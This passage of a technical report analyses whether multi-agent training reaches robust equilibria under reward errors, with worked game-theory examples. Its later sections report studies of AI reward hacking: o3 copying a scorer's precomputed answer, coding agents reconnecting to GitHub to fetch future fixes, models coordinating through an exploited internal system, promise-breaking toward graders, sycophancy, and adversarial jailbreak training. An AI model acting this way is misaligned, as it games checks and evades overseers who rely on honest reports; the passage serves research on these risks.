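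The margin does not determine the size of the basin by itself. Imagine a version with ten hunters in which a stag hunt succeeds only if all ten take part. The payoffs are the same, so the margin is still 1, but each hunter now has to rely on nine others:

| Overpayment for hare | Margin of the stag equilibrium | Threshold with two hunters | Random starts that lead to stag, two hunters | Threshold with ten hunters |
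|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 16% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 4.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 97.5% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

The thresholds assume that all hunters start at the same probability. For the random starts, two hunters each start at a probability chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 and follow multiplicative weights in continuous time. An error of 0.5 halves the margin but removes more than two-thirds of the basin.

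In general, suppose the intended payoff slopes change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the reward error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. At distance $r$ from the target, moving further away then costs at least $m - \varepsilon - Lr$ per unit. The training payoffs therefore push agents towards the target whenever

$$r < \frac{m - \varepsilon}{L}.$$

For two stag hunters, $m = 1$ and $L = 4$ when distance is measured in probability. The formula gives a radius of 0.25 without the error and 0.125 with it. These are exactly the distances from 100% to the two thresholds. With ten hunters, $L$ is 36, because a small drop in everyone's reliability makes a successful hunt much less likely.

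With noisy feedback, a smaller margin also requires slower learning. In the proof by Lotidis and colleagues, the permitted learning rate falls faster than the square of the drift towards the target, so halving the drift cuts the permitted rate by more than a factor of four. Agents may still do well at higher rates than the proof allows.

A designer can at least study the basin in the training game by running training from many starting points and measuring how often agents reach the target under the actual reward. Calculating the threshold from the intended payoffs would be a mistake, because in the stag hunt it would lead the designer to wrongly accept a start at 80%.

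### Policy gradients and FTRL

Developers mostly train agents with policy gradient methods, which shift a policy in the direction that raises its expected return. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) studies these methods in stochastic games, also called Markov games. After each episode, an agent can estimate its gradient with REINFORCE, which multiplies the total reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. Each agent needs to see only its own rewards.

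Their results are encouraging for the argument. In a strict equilibrium of these games, each agent has a deterministic policy, and any agent that deviates loses reward to first order. This is the condition for a robust equilibrium, so we can still subtract $\varepsilon$ from $m$. Giannou and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to such an equilibrium with high probability when it starts nearby and the learning rate falls at a suitable speed. If the agents also keep a running total of their gradients, as in FTRL, they reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many episodes. The bound on that number rises as the margin shrinks, and halving the margin multiplies the bound by 16 if the learning rate falls like $1/n^{0.75}$ over $n$ episodes.

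Local equilibria are also less of a worry in this setting. Giannou and colleagues use a known property of stochastic games, that an agent's gain from any change of policy is at most a constant times the best first-order gain. An agent that can't gain from any small change therefore can't gain from a large one either. The constant is finite only if agents can reach every situation under every policy, and it can be very large when some situations are rare.

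These theorems assume that the agent stores a separate probability for every action in every situation and adjusts it directly. They don't cover policies computed by a neural network or methods based on a softmax, which Giannou and colleagues leave to future work.

The softmax makes a real difference. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write out the update of an ordinary softmax policy gradient in a game with one situation:

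$$y_{t+1}(a) = y_t(a) + \gamma\, x_t(a)\left[ u_t(a) - \bar u_t \right].$$

Here $y_t(a)$ is the score of action $a$, $x_t(a)$ its probability, $u_t(a)$ its payoff and $\bar u_t$ the agent's average payoff. Multiplicative weights has the same update without the factor $x_t(a)$, since subtracting the average from every score does not change the softmax probabilities. The factor makes an agent learn very slowly about actions it rarely takes.

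Near a strict equilibrium, every other action has a below-average payoff, so its score still falls and the agent still moves towards the equilibrium, but much more slowly than under multiplicative weights. With a learning rate of 1, two stag hunters close to the equilibrium would still hunt hare with probability about 1/2,000 after 1,000 rounds, compared with around $e^{-1000}$ under multiplicative weights.

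The factor also changes the basin of attraction. Suppose one hunter starts with a 95% probability of hunting stag and the other with 30%, and both learn in small steps. Under multiplicative weights, both end up hunting hare, because the first hunter loses confidence in stag faster than the second gains it. Under softmax policy gradient, both end up hunting stag, because the first hunter is already almost certain to hunt stag and its strategy hardly changes while the second shifts toward stag. A designer therefore cannot show that training starts in the right basin without knowing which algorithm the agents use.

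Slow movement near a corner is a drawback when conditions change. Hennes and colleagues tested an agent in matching pennies against an opponent that shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. They gave the agent a third action that always loses. The regret of softmax policy gradient then grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while that of multiplicative weights stayed constant. They fixed this with a one-line change that applies the payoff advantage directly to the scores. The modified method reduces to multiplicative weights in the simple case, and it adapted faster than the standard method in poker and other card games, including with neural networks.

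Natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to allow for the shape of the softmax, also removes the factor. In a game with one situation, it is the same as multiplicative weights. But it can still stall where the gradient is almost zero. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (2022) reports a test in which agents using it stayed in such a region from about iteration 100 to 400, although some agent could still gain by deviating. A developer who took the small gradient as a sign of convergence would have stopped training before the agents reached an equilibrium.

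An entropy bonus changes the equilibrium that training aims for. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) proves that natural policy gradient with enough entropy regularization converges at a geometric rate to a smoothed equilibrium. The slope of entropy becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero, so even a tiny bonus, treated as a payoff perturbation, exceeds every margin, and no exact corner remains an equilibrium. At low temperatures the smoothed equilibrium can be very close to the corner, so the practical loss may be small, but the theorem about robust equilibria no longer describes where training ends.

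### Corners in policy space and in weight space

A robust equilibrium must lie at a corner, but the space of a neural network's weights has no corners. Each weight can be any real number, so the weights can move in every direction, and at an equilibrium the reward's slope is zero in all of them. Adding a small slope to the reward then moves the equilibrium. If the weights are the strategies, the premise that the target is strategically robust is therefore never true.

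The space of policies does have corners, which are the policies that always take the same action in the same situation, so the argument has to treat policies as the strategies. But that makes the premise about learning doubtful, because a network does not adjust each probability separately. Changing one weight changes its behaviour in many situations at once.

Suppose an agent gains 2 points by checking its work on a hard task and loses 1 by checking on an easy one, and both kinds are equally common. The best policy, checking only the hard tasks, has a margin of 1. Suppose also that the agent's network is so small that a single weight sets the same probability of checking for both kinds of task. The network cannot represent the best policy, so it learns to check everything, for a net gain of 1 per pair of one hard and one easy task. If a reward error changes the gain to 1.4 and the loss to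 1.6, the best policy stays the same, as the theorem guarantees. But checking everything now loses 0.2 per pair, so the network learns to check nothing. The best policy's margin therefore does not protect what the network learns when the network cannot represent that policy. Larger networks can represent far more policies but also share weights across situations.

Learning in weight space has further complications. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, show that gradient learning can converge to points that are not equilibria at all. For example, let two agents choose real numbers, and let their payoffs be

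$$u_1 = -x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2, \qquad u_2 = \tfrac12 x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2.$$

Learning in small steps converges to $(0, 0)$. Yet if the first agent stays at 0, the second receives $x_2^2/2$, so 0 is its worst choice. The second agent stays there because whenever it moves away, the first agent's reaction pushes it back.

Gradient learning can also avoid genuine equilibria. Suppose both agents receive $-\tfrac12 x_1^2 - \tfrac12 x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2$. At $(0, 0)$ each agent loses by moving alone, but both gain if they move equally far in opposite directions. Gradient learning moves them apart from almost every start, so it almost never converges to $(0, 0)$. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient learning avoids all equilibria of this kind. They also found that the global equilibrium is of this kind in many randomly generated linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark for multi-agent learning.

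A nearby equilibrium does survive in weight space. Mazumdar and colleagues cite a result that in almost all smooth games of this kind, a small change in the agents' costs does not change the character of any local equilibrium, and they infer that slightly biased gradients do not drastically change learning near one. How far the equilibrium moves depends on curvature. For a single weight $w$ with payoff $-kw^2/2$, a slope error of 0.01 moves the best value by $0.01/k$, which is 0.01 if $k = 1$ but 1 if $k = 0.01$. Large networks usually have many directions with almost no curvature. Moving along them often has little effect on behaviour in familiar situations but may have more in unfamiliar ones.

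Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, try to connect the two spaces by studying zero-sum games that are well behaved in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. The main danger is that the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how outputs respond to weights, becomes nearly singular. Some changes in output then become almost impossible to make, and training can stall away from any equilibrium. They prove that two-layer networks will, with high probability, avoid this and get as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium if the networks are wide enough, start from suitable random weights and take turns updating.

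The required width grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples with 100 input dimensions require about ten million hidden units. The proof also relies on the weights staying in a bounded region around their starting values. A network that ends in a softmax can reach a corner only if some of its scores grow without limit, so this method cannot prove convergence to a corner for such networks.

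A language model can usually express the same answer in many ways that earn almost the same reward. A policy that always picks one wording therefore has a tiny margin, and a trivial error in the reward can make another wording score higher. A more realistic target is a set of outputs, such as all the honest answers to a question. If leaving the set lowers an agent's reward enough, the set stays closed under better replies despite moderate errors, even though the wording may keep changing.

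### An agent that exploits the others' learning

The convergence theorem assumes that every agent learns by FTRL. If one agent instead anticipates how the others learn, it can keep them away from a robust equilibrium. Consider this game, where the first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

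Agent 1 earns 1 more from up than from down whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's best reply to up is left. The only equilibrium is therefore (up, left). It is strict with a margin of 1, and two FTRL agents with exact payoffs reach it from any starting point.

Now suppose agent 2 uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and starts at 99% left, while agent 1 plays down in every round. Right gives agent 2 a higher reward, so it shifts toward right and is equally likely to play either action after about 46 rounds. By round 92, agent 1 has recovered its early losses, and from then on it earns nearly 2 points per round. Over 1,000 rounds it earns about 1,900 points, compared with 1,000 at the equilibrium. Agent 2 has low regret and eventually earns as much as at the equilibrium, so its own reward gives little sign that anything has gone wrong.

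Agent 1 does not need an explicit model of agent 2 to behave this way. If its training optimises reward over periods long enough to include agent 2's learning, playing down is the better policy. The margin of 1 measures only what agent 1 loses in a single round, not what it can gain by changing agent 2's later behaviour.

Zero-sum games limit this kind of exploitation. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so the exploiter's total gain above the value of the game (the average payoff it can guarantee itself) cannot exceed the learner's regret. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) found that noisy feedback often does not remove the remaining gain. In their example, a goalkeeper learns from a kicker's past penalties. A kicker who always randomises equally gains nothing, but one who alternates between slightly favouring one side and slightly favouring the other can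 profit from the goalkeeper's adjustments. Under certain conditions on the game and the noise, the total gain grows at least in proportion to the sum of the learner's learning rates.

If the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, that sum grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that in games that are not zero-sum, an exploiter's gain can grow in proportion to $T$, as agent 1's does. Cooperating AI agents usually play such games, so a designer cannot rely on low regret to keep them at the target if one of them learns to steer the others.

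## Reward errors that grow under optimisation or depend on behaviour

The convergence argument assumes that the training reward stays within a small, fixed distance of the intended one. But training moves agents towards behaviour that the reward overrates, so an error that was small on average before training can become large. The error can also change with the agents' behaviour if developers keep refitting the reward to new outputs.

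### How a small average error hides a large one

Suppose an agent can give three kinds of answer. Under the intended reward, a good answer is worth 1 and a poor answer 0. A trick answer, such as one with a phrase that confuses the grader, is also worth 0, but the training reward scores it 20. Before training, the agent gives good and poor answers equally often and a trick answer once in 10,000. The average error of the training reward is then 0.002, far below the limit of 0.5 that the half-margin rule sets for a margin of 1. A developer who checks 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of seeing no trick answer.

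Multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 gives this course of training:

| Round | Trick answers | Average error | Average training reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.66 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 19% | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 62% | 12.5 | 12.7 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.00 |

The intended reward rises at first, because good answers gain on poor ones, and then collapses. (The table assumes that the agent learns the score of every kind of answer in each round. An agent that sees only the scores of its own answers would first have to stumble on a trick answer.)

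If the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on an output that makes up a share $p$ of the data can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. The average therefore limits the worst error only if the data contain every relevant output often enough, which is harder to ensure in games. If three agents with ten actions each choose at random while developers collect data, each combination of actions makes up a thousandth of the data. An average error of 0.01 then allows an error of 10 on the target or on any of the 27 deviations that matter for it. With continuous actions, the slopes would have to be accurate too.

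A high correlation between the two rewards gives no better protection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the agent before training. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the example, the correlation is about 0.93 before training, yet training cuts the true reward from 0.5 to almost nothing.

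### Hackable rewards and over-optimisation

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier, stricter definition. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the average return under one and lowers it under the other. In one of its examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the training reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the training reward but lower under the intended reward, so the pair is hackable. If the training reward gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, no such reversal exists among policies that don't randomise.

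When policies can randomise freely, almost every pair of reward functions is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies the same way and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same average return. The average return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two such functions increase in the same direction or one is constant, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

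However, a hackable reward can still have the right equilibrium. If the training reward gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0.1 for each other room, the pair is hackable, but cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both rewards. A pair counts as hackable if any harmful change of policy exists, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which changes training will make.

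*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the training data for proxy reward models. As a language model was optimised against a proxy and moved away from its starting policy, its gold score first rose and then fell. At a given divergence from the starting policy, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score.

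How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons between outputs and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the gain in intended reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of intended rewards across outputs, and $p$ is the chance that a given output is a possible answer to a given prompt. Their proof assumes the intended rewards are independent and normally distributed, but a law of the same form fitted their experiments closely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion.

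Because of the logarithm, more data helps only slowly. With $p = 1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, the logarithm is 13.3. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 15.6, which would increase the bound by only 8%. Optimising beyond that divergence brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy.

Such a limit on divergence is hard to reconcile with a target at a corner. A policy that always gives one particular output has a divergence of $\log(1/q)$ from a starting policy that gives it with probability $q$. A limit of 13.3 allows such a policy only if the starting policy gives that output at least once in 600,000 times, and most long answers are far less likely than that. A policy that spreads its probability over a set of outputs, such as all the honest answers to a question, can stay within the limit much more easily.

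### Reward hacking in frontier models

Developers of frontier models now see reward hacking regularly, and its frequency varies widely between tasks. The evaluation group METR reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large suite of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, possibly because the model could read the whole scoring function there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. In one run, o3 found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it as its own. The 0.7% average is therefore a poor guide to how often a model hacks on tasks where the scoring is easiest to exploit.

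METR tested the model after training, when its scores no longer earned it reward, and treats the hacking as a habit that training had reinforced. Other reports show hacking emerging during training as agents improve. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that learned to fix real software bugs. Their copies of the software could contain the later, corrected version, so the developers removed the usual routes to it. In later stages of training, agents found new routes, such as reconnecting their copy to GitHub or downloading the project's history. The developers then blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a network access tool, and manual inspection found that this effectively eliminated the hacking. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same flaw in its coding environments, where a model in training also looked up future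 fixes.

The reward was flawed from the start of training, but early agents were not skilled enough to exploit the flaw. Tests on their outputs would have missed it, just as tests before training miss the trick answer. Each repair also changed the game, so the agents did not learn in a fixed one.

Training may also teach agents to look for errors. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

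A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also trended upward during training, though more clearly in some than others. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader behaves as intended only where it believes the grader rewards doing so, so it can exploit a reward error without discovering it by trial and error.

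Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The paper calls this evidence suggestive and warns against pooling rates from different tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often, though their hacking methods have become more sophisticated.

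Small differences in training can greatly change how much a model hacks its reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most off-the-shelf models did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning. But when they were first trained to imitate about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking, reinforcement learning often amplified the hacking. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model still hardly ever hacked. *SimHack* (2026) found that the initial hacking rate does not determine when half of a model's attempts will be hacks. With the same starting model, changing the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task or the learning rate led to very different outcomes. A developer who knows only the reward and the starting policy therefore cannot calculate how large the error will become.

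Several agents can also exploit a flaw together. Rogero reports that OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months in 2026, at first to pass messages and coordinate. Days after OpenAI patched the vulnerabilities, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. If agents can coordinate like this, a reward error that benefits them only when several exploit it can lead them to leave an equilibrium that none would leave alone.

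### Attackers and defenders in joint training

Much of this evidence concerns models that train alone against a grader. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) instead train two language models against each other, using a method they call AdvGame. The Attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning. The Defender sees only the rewritten prompt, and should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject.

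The Attacker wins if the Defender mistakes one kind of request for the other. The game is not zero-sum, because if every bad answer counted as a success for the Attacker, it could win just by making the Defender produce gibberish. A KL penalty also discourages both models from moving away from their starting policies.

Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has a unique equilibrium, but they let the Defender's best reply depend on the original request. If harmful and harmless requests can lead to the same rewritten prompt, the best reply to that prompt depends on how often the Attacker produces it from each kind of request. Their argument therefore does not prove uniqueness for a Defender that sees only the rewritten prompt.

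A third language model acts as judge. In the main, pairwise version, it sees two answers together and picks the better one. In the pointwise version it scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three safety benchmarks, and the last is a score for helpfulness:

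| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Pointwise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No averaging of recent models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

With the pointwise judge, both models appeared to earn higher rewards during training, but the Defender was less safe and less helpful on the benchmarks. Paulus and colleagues point out that the reward curves are not comparable because different judges produced them. They take the worse benchmark results as evidence that models can exploit pointwise scores more easily. This is plausible, but they do not identify any answers that fooled the judge, and less consistent scores could also have made training worse without any exploitation.

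In the full method, a running average of recent versions of each model generates the training examples. Safety fell most when the current versions generated them instead. Attacks on WildJailbreak then succeeded almost six times as often, although the judge stayed the same. In this game, how the models learned mattered at least as much as how the judge compared their answers.

The Defender also resisted attacks less well when they were unlike those in training. PAIR, which writes readable prompts and adapts them to the model, succeeded 7.2% of the time, down from 45% against the original model. GCG, which can add unreadable strings, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against a Defender trained with an earlier zero-sum method. The Defender also became less helpful. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it helped with fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

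### Beliefs that fit the agent's own data

The flaws so far were present in the reward or the environment from the start, but a flaw can also grow when the agents' outputs become training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. OpenAI had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for this style tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then found many such answers in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, which can strengthen the habit in the next model. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures more often than its predecessor did.

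In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined an equilibrium concept for agents whose beliefs depend on data from their own actions. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply it to AI systems. The agent considers a limited set of models of the world, and the truth may not be among them. Write $Q(\cdot|a)$ for the true distribution of consequences after action $a$, and $Q_\theta(\cdot|a)$ for the distribution that model $\theta$ predicts. An agent with strategy $\pi$ comes to believe the models that best fit the data it generates:

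$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_a \pi(a)\, \text{KL}\left( Q(\cdot|a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot|a) \right).$$

The strategy $\pi$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief over the models in $\Theta^*(\pi)$ makes every action the strategy uses optimal. Agents in an ordinary Nash equilibrium judge their actions by the true payoffs, but an agent in a Berk-Nash equilibrium can keep choosing a bad action because the data from that action never contradict the belief that justifies it.

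Xu and colleagues use this to model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Raters approve an agreeing answer with probability $p_S$ and an honest correction with probability $p_H$. The agent, however, assumes that these probabilities are $\theta$ and $1 - \theta$, so it cannot represent raters who like both kinds of answer or neither. If it agrees in a share $s$ of its answers, the value that fits best is

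$$\theta^* = s\,p_S + (1-s)(1-p_H).$$

This is the share of ratings that seem to favour agreement, either because raters approved an agreeing answer or because they rejected an honest one. The agent prefers to agree if $\theta^*$ is above 1/2. The model predicts four kinds of long-run behaviour:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | The agent always agrees |
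| Below 50% | Above 50% | The agent is always honest |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either habit can persist |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | The agent switches back and forth |

Suppose raters approve 70% of agreeing answers and 90% of honest ones. An agent that knew both figures would be honest. But an agent that always agrees sees 70% approval, infers that honesty would earn only 30%, and keeps agreeing. It becomes honest only if its share of agreeing answers falls below two-thirds. Raising the approval of honesty to 99% only raises this threshold to 71%. Cutting the approval of agreement below 50% makes honesty the only stable outcome.

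If the rates are 20% for agreement and 40% for honesty, neither habit is stable. An agent that always agrees infers that honesty would earn 80% and switches. It then finds that honesty earns 40%, infers that agreement would earn 60%, and switches back. The outcome depends on the agent's memory. If it fits its belief to its whole history, its share of agreeing answers settles at 25%, where $\theta^*$ is 1/2, although it keeps switching between agreement and honesty from one answer to another.

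### Tests on prompted models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model chose between a sycophantic and an honest answer 50 times in a row, and its prompt listed its ten most recent choices and their rewards. They tried 100 combinations of approval rates and ran each one ten times.

The results broadly matched the table. Models were almost always honest when honesty usually earned approval and sycophancy usually didn't, and mostly sycophantic when the reverse was true. When both approval rates were high, behaviour varied widely between runs, and some stayed sycophantic. Models switched most often when both rates were low.

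In a second experiment, an honest action earned 10 points, while a deceptive one earned 100 if undetected and lost 100 if detected, so deception had the lower expected payoff whenever the chance of detection exceeded 45%. System prompts gave some models the fixed belief that detection was very unlikely, and these models kept deceiving nearly every time even as the real chance of detection approached 100%. Models given the fixed belief that detection was almost certain almost never deceived, even when it was impossible. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's prior beliefs, rather than the size of its rewards, determine whether it is safe.

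These experiments changed what the models read, not their weights, so they are weak evidence about training. In the deception experiment, the models may simply have followed the system prompt. The sycophancy result does not require a mistaken theory of what raters like. A model that repeats its last choice after approval and switches after disapproval would also mostly choose honesty if only honesty earned approval. It would switch in 80% of steps if both kinds of answer earned approval 20% of the time, but in only 20% of steps if both earned it 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues argue that learning from a prompt approximates Bayesian updating, but ordinary reinforcement learning need not involve any belief about raters. If honest answers earn approval 90% of the time and sycophantic ones 70%, a policy gradient method shifts the agent towards honesty as long as it initially gives both kinds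 of answer.

The trap can arise in training if the reward model, rather than the agent, has the mistaken theory. Suppose developers keep refitting a reward model with the single parameter $\theta$ to ratings of the agent's current answers, and treat the raters' approval as the intended reward. With the same approval rates, agreement is always worth 0.2 less than honesty. The fitted reward instead gives agreement an advantage of

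$$\theta^* - (1 - \theta^*) = 1.2s - 0.8.$$

This difference is −0.8 for an agent that is always honest and +0.4 for one that always agrees. At $s = 1/2$ it is −0.2, the correct value, so an auditor who compared the two rewards at that point would find no error in the difference.

Learning can still converge to honesty, though the agent is not playing a single fixed game, because the fitted reward favours honesty as long as the agent agrees less than two-thirds of the time. A developer who wants to know whether honesty would survive repeated refitting should therefore measure the error of a reward model fitted to answers from agents that are almost always honest.

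## Agents that act on different private estimates of the reward

When agents privately estimate the rewards before they act, their estimates differ slightly, so each agent has to guess what the others estimated. This guessing can stop them from playing a strict equilibrium, even when every estimate is nearly exact and the equilibrium would survive a much larger error that they all knew about.

### The email game

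*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed how this happens with two players whose computers exchange automatic messages. The same idea works in the stag hunt. Suppose hares are normally worth 3, but 1% of the time they are worth 5, which makes hare the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Only hunter 1 sees the value. If it is 3, hunter 1's computer emails hunter 2's, which replies, and the two computers keep confirming each other's emails until one goes missing. Each email has a 1% chance of going missing. Each hunter sees only the emails on its own computer.

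When hares are worth 3, an average of 99 emails arrive. In 98% of all hunts, both hunters know that hares are worth 3, yet neither ever hunts stag.

If hares are worth 5, hunter 1 hunts hare. If hunter 2 receives no email, either hares are worth 5 or the first email went missing, and there is a 50.25% chance that hares are worth 5. Stag therefore yields hunter 2 less than 2 on average, while hare yields about 4, so hunter 2 hunts hare. If hunter 1 sends the first email and gets no reply, either the email or the reply went missing, and there is a 50.25% chance that it was the email. If it was the email, hunter 2 hunts hare, so stag yields hunter 1 less than 2 on average, while hare yields 3. The same calculation applies to hunter 2 after one email, to hunter 1 after one reply, and so on without end.

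Each email that arrives adds a level of knowledge. Hunter 2 learns that hares are worth 3, then hunter 1 learns that hunter 2 knows this, then hunter 2 learns that hunter 1 knows that hunter 2 knows. Common knowledge means that every such statement is true, however long. Rubinstein argues that even a very large finite number of levels is no substitute for it.

The argument depends on the rare hare worth 5. If hares were always worth less than 4, two hunters who ignored their emails and always hunted stag would be in equilibrium. The half-margin rule therefore still holds when payoff errors stay below half the margin in every situation. It fails here because they do so in only 99% of hunts.

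### A stag hunt with an uncertain hare

Small errors in measuring payoffs have the same effect as lost emails. In a global game, each player observes the payoffs with a slight private error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed that in two-player games with two actions each, players who rule out dominated strategies step by step end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors vanish. Their *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) works through the case where only the value of a hare is uncertain.

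Here, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and hunting stag alone is worth 0. The value of a hare, $x$, is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that extends below 0 and above 4. Each hunter sees $x$ plus an independent error that averages to zero.

A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare, whatever the other does. Now take a hunter whose estimate is exactly 4. The other hunter's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is at least a 50% chance that the other hunts hare. Stag then pays at most 2, and hare is clearly better. It is also better at estimates slightly below 4, which gives both hunters a lower threshold from which to repeat the argument. In general, if both hunt hare whenever their estimate is above $c$, then at an estimate of $c$ stag pays at most

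$$4 \times \tfrac12 = 2.$$

The threshold therefore keeps falling until it reaches 2. The same argument from the other end starts with estimates below 0, where stag is always better, and raises the lower threshold to 2. Each hunter hunts stag if their estimate is below 2 and hare if it is above 2.

Smaller errors increase the number of steps but do not change this result. If errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the first step lowers the threshold from 4 to 3.85, and ruling out stag at an estimate of 3 takes 11 steps. With errors a tenth as large, it takes more than a hundred. If both hunters could see the true value, hunting stag together would be a strict equilibrium for any hare worth less than 4. With private errors, the hunters give up the better outcome whenever hares are worth clearly more than 2.

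Larger groups do worse. If a hunt needs all $n$ hunters, the estimate of a hunter at the threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the $n$ estimates, so the chance that everyone else hunts stag is only $1/n$. The threshold is then $4/n$, or 0.4 for ten hunters.

Agents can reach the same outcome without reasoning through these steps. If both start by always hunting stag and then repeatedly adopt the best reply to each other's current policy, their first update has them hunt hare at estimates above 4, their second at estimates above 3.85, and so on down the same sequence.

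For larger games, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that only one strategy profile survives as the errors vanish, provided that each player's higher actions become more attractive when others choose higher actions. However, the surviving profile can depend on the exact distribution of the errors.

### Robustness to incomplete information

The email game and the global game each make payoffs uncertain in one particular way. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria survive every way of doing so. They consider every game with the same players and actions as the original game in which, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, every player knows that its own payoffs are the original ones. Otherwise, payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium of the original game is robust to incomplete information if, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every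 such game has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same distribution of actions.

Their main test measures how much confidence in the others an equilibrium requires. A profile is $p$-dominant, for a list of probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$, if each player $i$ does best to play its part whenever it thinks the others will play theirs with probability at least $p_i$. Kajii and Morris prove that a $p$-dominant equilibrium is robust if

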